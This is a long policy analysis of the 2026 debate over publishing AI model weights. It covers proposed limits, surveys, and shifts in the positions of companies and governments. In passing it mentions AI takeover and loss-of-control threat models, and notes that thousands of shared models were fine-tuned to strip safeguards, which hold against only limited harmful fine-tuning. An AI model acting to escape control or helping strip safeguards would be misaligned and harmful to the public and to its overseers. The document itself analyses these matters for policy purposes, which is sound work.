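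"Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote in the post. He doesn't think such bans are useful, because they address neither of his two main fears. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Whether that government publishes the weights is irrelevant, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may carry more of this risk than closed ones, but that keeping them from American businesses wouldn't help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

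He asks for three measures instead. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He expects this mainly to keep China from building stronger models than the United States, and also to make it harder to train models that American law does not cover.

He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly defeats the chip controls. He says it can bring China to within a few months of the United States, but not level with it. The companies that do this often publish their weights, but he objects to a rival state catching up, and that objection would still apply if they kept the weights private.

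The third measure is mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Amodei thinks testing, rather than assumption, should establish whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions promising research on safer open-weight models, including work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training in separable modules.

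He agrees with much of the letter, including that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that biology will strongly favour attackers. Sufficiently capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

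Amodei presents this as a worry and says that rigorous testing should settle such questions. Testing can settle only part of this one, because evaluators can measure how much a model helps someone make a virus, but not how quickly a country can develop and distribute a vaccine, which depends on laboratories, factories and clinical trials.

### Proposed restrictions, from testing to a halt

Testing is the mildest restriction that people have proposed. In his June essay, Amodei compares it to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. An independent evaluator would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

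People can support testing before release without a firm forecast, as long as they think some model may soon be dangerous enough to justify it. Some strong supporters of open weights also support testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that AI companies get legal permission to cooperate on security and, in return, publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

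A threshold based on computing power assumes that dangerous models will take a lot of computing power to train. Amodei's own account of distillation gives a reason to doubt that forecast. If a company can get close to the frontier with much less computing power, regulators need either a threshold low enough to cover distilled models or some other sign of capability.

Staged release is stricter because it delays open access even when nobody has shown that a model is dangerous. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, proposes a version in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Vetted defenders get access first, through the company's servers, to find flaws and patch systems. Vetted customers can then fine-tune the model while the company still holds the weights and can cut them off. The public gets monitored access next, and the company releases the weights last, if the evidence supports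 it. The company hasn't yet said what evidence would justify each step.

Before it published its Inkling models, Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test them. It also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. That was a sensible test for models behind the frontier, but a model more capable than any existing open one would need a different standard, as the company recognises. Özcan and colleagues would make the conditions for release stricter as capability rises, and suggest that in future some weights might go only to verified users. Staged release assumes that defenders can make real progress between stages, and that no competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

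Capability limits can apply before release, stopping a company from training a model or using it internally. Amodei (2026) proposed such limits on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his principles for legislation, the government could block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

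These proposals depend on a stronger forecast than testing does, that capability may soon improve faster than people can make it safe. Most of them concern what happens inside companies, but Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised publication before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he asked whether models that help discover drugs, but might also help someone create a bioweapon more powerful than any before, should be open-source.

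The strictest proposal is to halt the development of more powerful AI worldwide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of Bourgon's institute, supports this and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The case for a halt depends on the strongest forecast, that superhuman AI is within reach and nobody will learn to align it in time. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

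Enforcing a halt would also require frontier models to remain expensive to train. A commenter on the forum post about *AI 2027* points out that governments could find a training run that needs a huge building full of chips, just as they can find a uranium enrichment plant. But a fine-tuning run costing about $4,500 had made one small model competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics. That model was very bad at almost everything else, so it is only weak evidence of what cheap training might do. If cheap methods could add dangerous abilities to models that people already have, halting large training runs wouldn't be enough.

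### Foreign releases and limits that work as bans

One objection to testing is that American rules don't bind the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. Amodei concedes that testing "would need to be global" to be effective, with China taking part. His argument against banning Chinese models also applies to an American testing rule, which would do little to stop a criminal from downloading an untested model from a foreign website.

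Özcan and colleagues compared practice in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted rule for when developers should publish advanced models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks before deciding to release it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it as well. That is plausible, but cooperation on hacking is less so, because governments hack each other. Testing in one country would still have some value. Closed American models usually reach a capability first, so testing them could give defenders some months' warning before open models catch up, though it couldn't stop those models from appearing.

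The other objection is that a capability limit may amount to a ban. Astral Codex Ten calls Anthropic's support for open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can still offer it to some customers by adding filters or restricting access, but an open-weight developer can do neither after releasing the weights. The same rule would therefore stop more open releases than closed ones.

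Developers might avoid this by removing dangerous material from the training data. Thinking Machines thinks this could work in biology, where much of the knowledge comes from particular documents, though a capable model might work out what is missing. Hacking is probably harder to separate, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. If it can't be separated, a limit set at the level of Mythos would block the strongest open-weight models until society had better defences. Thinking Machines notes that a model held back today may become safe to publish later. But if defences improve more slowly than models do, each new generation has to wait longer than the one before.

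## Where forecast and policy position come apart

It seems natural for people who expect rapid progress to want limits on open weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), for example, argues that because capabilities have risen quickly and will probably keep rising, publishing an AI model carries a higher risk of misuse and accidents than publishing ordinary software.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, has called open-sourcing it "just sheer catastrophe" (quoted in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it "irresponsible" to publish the weights of any model that can create weapons of mass destruction.

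Other people who expect rapid progress reach different conclusions. Jeremy Howard (2026), a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, wants to spread the most powerful AI as widely as possible. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has decided not to campaign against open weights. Stephen Casper, who studies safeguards at MIT, said in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that safety research needs open models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, by contrast, has long doubted that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, but he wants tougher regulation, according to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus slams White House AI policy as disorganized and weak*.

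| | Favours limits on release | Does not campaign for limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects rapid progress** | Yudkowsky, on open-sourcing AI: "just sheer catastrophe" | Howard, on self-improving AI: "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". Alexander: "I'm also neutral about open weights AI". Casper, on open models: "they diffuse power and influence and they enable a lot of safety research" |
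| **Expects slower progress, or doubts language models** | Marcus, in PulseAugur's paraphrase: the White House's testing order is too weak and voluntary | LeCun: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no". Narayanan and Kapoor: promote open models "cautiously" |

The table makes some of these positions look more definite than they are. Howard writes as if AI companies have already begun to automate their research, but gives no dates. Casper's forecast is about open-weight models, which he expects to keep arriving every few weeks and to stay a few months behind closed ones. "Limits" also covers very different policies. Yudkowsky wants a halt, while Amodei, who also expects rapid progress, wants mandatory testing and opposes a ban on open weights.

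### Concentrated power as the greater danger

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues against proposals to license AI models and monitor their use. He says such rules would stop people who obey them, but a rich group could still train its own model, and an unscrupulous one could obtain someone else's by blackmail, bribery or theft. Only such groups would then have humanity's most powerful technology, and they might become stronger than any state. Howard adds that large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

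Howard's argument for wide access gets stronger as AI gets more capable. If AI stayed as limited as a spreadsheet, controlling it wouldn't let anyone dominate a country. So the forecast of very capable AI that leads Yudkowsky to want a halt gives Howard more reason to want wide access.

Howard applied the same idea to recursive self-improvement on 10 June 2026, in a Twitter thread that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his site. Howard suggested that anyone who wants to slow self-improvement should have the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. He wrote that the frontier would then stand still "by definition", but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would still make it harder for one company to keep extending its lead, since it couldn't use its best model for research while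 that model ranked first. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite of his proposal by using its top model for its own research and threatening to sabotage others who tried the same.

Wide access does not require open weights, though, since Howard's rule would let rivals use the top model through a paid interface. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) explains why this might not be enough, warning of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot properly inspect, adapt or control. A company that sells access can also change its terms or cut a customer off.

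Open weights give less independence to people who cannot afford to run them. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that computers became smaller and more widely distributed after the 1970s, but AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. It suggests that concentrated power could be the "default path", because only a few organisations will be able to pay for the best systems. Publishing weights helps universities, smaller companies and governments that can rent the hardware, but it does much less for an individual with a laptop.

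Spreading a model also reduces some dangers while increasing others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder of a dangerous model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it to start a pandemic. With ten holders, the chance that someone does so in a given year is 1 in 100,000. With a million holders, it is about 63%. But the danger that one holder will dominate everyone else falls when rivals have the same model, and it may fall a long way before the number of holders nears a million. With 300 holders, the chance of a pandemic in this example is still only 0.03% a year, and no single company has a monopoly.

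In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier. He wants a shared research organisation with enough resources to compete, which would also address the cost of computing, rather than "openness at all costs". The fear of concentrated power is thus a reason to spread access beyond a few companies, but it isn't by itself enough to justify letting everyone download the weights.

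### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander shares some of this concern. In his August 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, he writes that open weights could determine whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He also doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long term. He is neutral because of his view of when a danger is worth campaigning against in advance.

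He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once they happen, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face breach. Advocates lose a lot of goodwill when they demand sacrifices in advance, so he thinks they should do so only when waiting for a smaller disaster would leave too little time to act. An AI takeover meets this condition because it would come with little warning and the alignment research needed to stop it could take years.

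Criminal misuse doesn't meet that standard, because he expects attacks to start small and governments to react, even if hackers do billions of dollars of damage first. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but most bioterrorists have been bad at it. The median number of deaths on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero, and traditional agents such as anthrax and ricin are hard to use on a large scale. The closed models' lead also gives people some time to prepare.

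The rest of Alexander's argument is political. Supporters of open weights form a strong coalition and are sure they are right, so he expects a campaign against open weights to "burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail". He would rather state his prediction publicly, take no action and save that capital for preventing a takeover. He thinks safety advocates could still support good policies that happen to hurt open weights, as long as they admitted the damage. According to him, most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral too. He knows of none that focuses on opposing open weights, although he says he may have missed one.

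Alexander admits that progress may be too fast for any warning attack to happen. Even if one does, it helps only if governments act on it quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first attack comes when the best downloadable model makes an attacker twice as effective, and that a ban takes six months. If effectiveness doubles every four months, people can download a model that makes attackers almost six times as effective by the time the ban begins. If it doubles every month, that model makes them 128 times as effective. In either case, the weights remain in circulation after the ban. Alexander's confidence that governments would act before things got much worse therefore depends on progress being slow compared with legislation.

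He objected in 2016 when OpenAI planned to be open, because he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with a copy could then run their own frontier laboratory. He still fears superintelligence, but he changed his mind about openness because he learned how much training and computing power matter in building AI. He now thinks people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it.

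That could change, and his old worry would apply again, if AI agents become able to improve open models cheaply. The Locus result on PostTrainBench is an early sign of such improvement, though it was not yet cheap.

### Open weights as a tool for safety research

In the subtitle of his talk, Casper calls open-weight models "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable". He told an audience of safety researchers that a Hugging Face search for "uncensored" or "abliterated", labels for models that users have fine-tuned to remove safeguards, returned about 7,000 models. He also cited the Internet Watch Foundation, which found that people who make images of child sexual abuse prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates the content. He expected 2026 to be a very big year for these models and their risks.

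Even so, Casper finds it "really hard to overstate" how beneficial open models are for spreading power and for safety research. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights. This doesn't show that researchers need the weights of the best models, since much of that work might be possible on smaller or older ones.

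Someone who most fears losing control of AI can accept some additional misuse in exchange for better research on preventing a takeover. The acceptable amount depends on how likely a takeover is and how much the research reduces that likelihood, and nobody has good measurements of either.

Casper responds to the risks by trying to make open models safer. He has worked on removing hazardous material from the training data. He says even the best safeguards added later withstand only a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. Another idea is to publish most of a model's layers but keep some on the developer's servers, so that nobody else can run the whole model alone. Casper says researchers still have to make this secure, efficient and competitive.

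Casper is optimistic about what developers could do, but they have been slow to take up the testing this approach requires. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), a RAND paper that Casper co-wrote, proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

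### Support for limits without a forecast of rapid progress

Marcus's case for regulation concerns harm that AI may already be doing. According to PulseAugur, he complained that the White House's testing order doesn't address harms like those Florida alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI, and he pointed to New York's subpoena of the company as an example of states filling the gap. This case doesn't depend on a forecast, because a faulty product can hurt its users even if it never improves. Marcus doesn't support every restriction on access, though, and he criticised a Commerce Department export-control order as a panicked measure that could damage the American AI industry.

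His criticisms are about AI products in general. A mandatory test would limit open releases only if it applied to them. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's current voluntary safety review seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that many American startups use. MacCarthy wants the review to include them.

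Others oppose open weights for economic reasons. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) criticises the policy analyst Dean Ball for arguing that free models will eliminate the investment needed to reach the frontier. It replies that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that if customers switch, they have decided the best models aren't worth the extra cost. Ball also sees China's releases partly as "the normal Chinese strategy of aggressive exports".

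This reply doesn't account for the lag before a free model nearly as good as a new one appears. If that lag is four months, the new model can be worth a great deal to society and still lose money for its developer. Ball's worry is therefore more serious if the lag is short, even if no model ever becomes dangerous.

### Survey evidence

These cases show that people can combine almost any forecast with almost any policy, but not how often they do. Most people who expect rapid progress may still want limits on open weights. Finding out would require a survey that asks the same people when they expect powerful AI and whether developers should publish its weights. No such survey appears to exist, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

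Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, recruited through professional networks, for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The median respondent expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey described as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032. When asked about speed and safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed. The policy questions covered matters such as arms control and testing, but not open release.

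One reason people with the same forecast may want different policies is that they tolerate different levels of risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked survey respondents how much risk of an AI catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% put the limit below 1%, 12% put it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too unsure to give a figure. Two people who both expect a 5% risk may therefore disagree about whether it is acceptable.

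In an earlier survey of AI researchers, 29% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% did not (Tech Brew, 2025). Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. This links a forecast to a policy position, but thinking that AGI is inevitable isn't the same as thinking it is near, and general optimism about technology could explain both answers.

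*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compares views across professions. The safety researchers among its 111 respondents mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Only about ten respondents (9.3%) were safety researchers.

Surveys that ask about openness tend to leave out timelines. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences how openly scientists should share different parts of their research. It breaks the answers down by region and workplace. The questions were about research in general and came years before the current dispute over weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* mentions a 2025 poll in which experts split over banning future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. That question assumes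 the models are dangerous, so a respondent can answer it without any view on when they will arrive.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel forecast, among other things, the future benchmark scores of open and proprietary models (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The panel does not ask them whether developers should publish a model at a stated level of capability. If it did, it could directly test whether their forecasts are linked to their positions on release.

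## How companies and governments changed position as models improved

Changes of position over time are the next best evidence on whether forecasts drive release policy, without a survey that asks about both timelines and release. Models improved greatly between 2016 and 2026. If forecasts do drive policy, organisations should have become more cautious about open release as dangerous capabilities got closer, and should be able to name the capability that changed their minds. But competition also intensified in this period, so a company that stopped publishing its models may have been protecting the public, its revenue or both.

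### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI started in December 2015 with a promise to share its research widely. On 2 January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote an email about an essay by Scott Alexander that opposed this plan. Sutskever accepted that if AI suddenly became far more capable, publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its original mission.

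In this email, Sutskever based a policy directly on a forecast. But he also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. When OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it gave two reasons, competition and safety.

OpenAI then became more open, although advanced AI was much closer than in 2016. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They were far more capable than GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI had held back for nine months.

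The release still fits Sutskever's reasoning if the deciding factor is how close a model is to the frontier. OpenAI rated the larger gpt-oss model roughly equal to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, and two days later released the stronger GPT-5 without its weights. OpenAI also used a test it lacked in 2019. It fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks and concluded that the model stayed below the "High" level in its safety policy for both biology and hacking. Competition probably led OpenAI to release an open-weight model in 2025, and the tests helped it decide what was safe to release.

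Meta's position has changed more often. When it published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open source that openly gave business reasons. Meta doesn't sell access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI, and it didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI as it depends on Apple's phones. On misuse, he argued that large institutions running AI at scale could restrain smaller bad actors. He expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. In a podcast interview that April, he had said Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and release seemed irresponsible.

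In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He concluded that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he also gave a commercial reason for caution, saying that some models had become too big for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. By then, Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Meta was spending heavily on a new laboratory to catch up.

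The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights. In August, Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi describes a Wall Street Journal essay from that summer in which Zuckerberg again argued that openness makes AI safer and that the main danger is concentrated power.

OpenAI and Meta now both keep their strongest models closed and release the weights of weaker ones. Fear of misuse and the wish to sell access to frontier models would each lead a company to do this, so the two companies' release decisions can't show which motive matters more.

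### American policy before and after Mythos

Governments don't sell models, so their changes of position might be easier to interpret than companies'. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the Biden administration not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that, as capabilities changed, the government keep collecting evidence, compare it with a set of risk indicators, and restrict access if the risk became high enough.

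Models were considerably stronger a year later, but the government had become friendlier to open weights. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models "founded on American values" and left developers to choose between open and closed release. It argued that open models had geopolitical value because they could become global standards. A change of president and competition from China explain this shift better than a forecast of capability does, although the plan also called for evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

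Claude Mythos Preview had a clearer effect on US policy. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in May that officials appeared to be rethinking their opposition to safety measures and were considering Pentagon tests for models that federal, state and local governments use. The next day, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a sharp change of approach. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, an executive order on 2 June set up voluntary testing before release and explicitly rejected mandatory licensing.

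The government also acted against models already on the market. In June, it told Anthropic about a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the government then imposed export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. Kahn (2026) notes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Britain began to assess how losing access to American models would harm it. To supporters of open weights, the suspension showed why people might want a model that nobody can switch off, while supporters of limits saw that the government could still withdraw a closed model after finding a problem.

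The suspension also worried Nathan Lambert, who wrote on 12 July in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) that earlier campaigns against open source had never had such an obvious precedent for enforcement. He thought the most likely next step was a ban or indefinite delay for any open-weight model meaningfully stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and he expected it within six months.

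Four days later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect America's lead. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) lists other restrictions that officials had weighed: an advisory against using Chinese models, a licence requirement through the Commerce Department's Entity List, and an order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. The administration had considered the liability order in 2025, long before Kimi K3.

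### The exemption for open models

On 4 August, officials showed AI companies the testing framework that the June order required. The White House doesn't plan to publish it, so the public knows its contents only through people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. Companies submit these models for a 30-day review before release and limit their own employees' access in the meantime. The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

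Another reason Chinese open models fall outside it is that it relies on developers who want to stay on good terms with the American government. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", and that the administration was handling restrictions on Chinese models separately.

This exemption is hard to explain by fear of capability alone, because the framework has the government review models that their developers can still withdraw, but not those that nobody can. Testing closed models gives some warning about open ones, but it doesn't show what people could do with a particular open model after fine-tuning it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to Axios that the administration was more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

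The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told the industry they might extend the framework to open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that open-weight models might face review if their capabilities made a breakthrough. That would bring the policy closer to the 2024 one. But outsiders can't tell how large a breakthrough would trigger review, because the order keeps both the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for coverage classified, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains.

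### Where American policy stood by December 2026

By late November, Lambert's ban had not happened, although his six months had several weeks left. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quotes a White House official describing the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models. It also reports that Trump and Vice-President Vance helped Huang get his job back as Nvidia's chief executive, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. But Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

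Officials had also stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The officials were discussing a rule requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The chairs of two House committees wanted to go further. Their November report, summarised in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), also calls for a national programme to build American alternatives.

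Members of Congress have introduced several bills. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to its sponsor's press release, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), lists it as still in committee. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The table also includes two bills that thezvi discusses.

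| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | The Commerce Department promotes American open models and publishes assessments of foreign adversaries' models | Helps American models and may discourage use of Chinese ones |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with full licensing only above very high revenue and spending | Little or none at first, though a regulator could change the thresholds |
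| AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers must be able to shut down a model or cut off customers | None on downloaded copies |
| Disclosure rule | Companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | Discourages use of Chinese models |
| House committee chairs' proposals | Federal agencies and contractors stop using Chinese open-weight models, and American developers get public computing power | Shifts demand from Chinese to American models |

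These proposals sort models by nationality, by the size of the developer or by where the model runs, rather than by what the model can do. Nationality matters for some risks. The Manhattan Institute cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. But nationality matters much less for misuse, since a criminal could use an equally capable American model in the same way. Uren finds the House report vague about specific security risks and thinks its bigger concern is that American companies cannot compete.

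*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the sponsors of the Open-Source AI Leadership Act of double standards. The criticism is fair where the bill requires assessments of biological and chemical threats only for foreign models, but weaker where the bill deals with censorship or with who can obtain Americans' data.

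### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes more of an attempt to tie its rules to capability. Developers of free, open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires of others, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. They lose this exemption if a model poses "systemic risk", and must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, as the developer of a closed model would. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine companies that ignore them.

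The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so a developer can estimate the total as follows:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, though a much more capable distilled model might stay under it. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model for other reasons.

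China has encouraged open release even as its models approached the frontier. On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he warned about AI's advance. The Wire China argued that China might now need limits.

China's position suits its companies. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of the larger Chinese open-weight models have permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Open release helps these companies win foreign users who might not trust a service that runs in China. The House report calls Chinese releases a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", according to Uren. Xi's call for openness fits that reading, but it doesn't show whether he expects open models to remain safe or thinks the strategic benefits are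 worth the risk.

### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

The possible restrictions on Chinese models led 25 companies and organisations to publish a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July 2026. More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft. Most signatories are businesses that build, host or use AI, including Lambert's company, Interconnects AI.

The signatories want policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They ask for targeted legal action against companies that unlawfully copy closed models, but not for broad limits on distillation. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can control the weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace. They still consider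 prohibition the wrong response.

The letter's signatories don't say how good they expect open models to become, how soon, or at what level of ability they would accept a restriction. They call restrictions "premature", which suggests that some might be justified later. They also want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, this would mean waiting to add protections until a model had caused harm.

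They also argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. The breach of Hugging Face in July supports their argument. The Manhattan Institute reports that when Hugging Face's staff asked closed models for help analysing the attack, safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. This shows that a defender can need a model that won't refuse. Giving vetted security teams access to closed models might meet the same need, but only for teams that had joined the programme before an attack.

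Supporters of open weights also compare them to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. thezvi replies that most of the reasons openness makes software safer don't apply to weights. A programmer can read source code and find the line that causes a fault, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Outside researchers can still find dangerous behaviour by testing an open model, but they can't repair the copies that other people have already downloaded.

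Leaving a forecast out of the letter probably made it easier to assemble a large coalition. People who think language models are nearly as good as they will ever get could sign alongside people who expect superintelligence and fear that one company will control it. thezvi quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who suspects that most people discussing open weights don't share the AI companies' vision of superhuman AI. If he is right, many signatories may assume slow progress without saying so, but there is no way to tell from the letter.

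### "Pacing the Frontier" and OpenAI's support for both letters

Four days later, employees of AI companies published a second letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Willison attributes their concern to intense competition between companies and to faster progress as AI automates AI research. The letter therefore depends on a forecast that progress may become too fast to manage.

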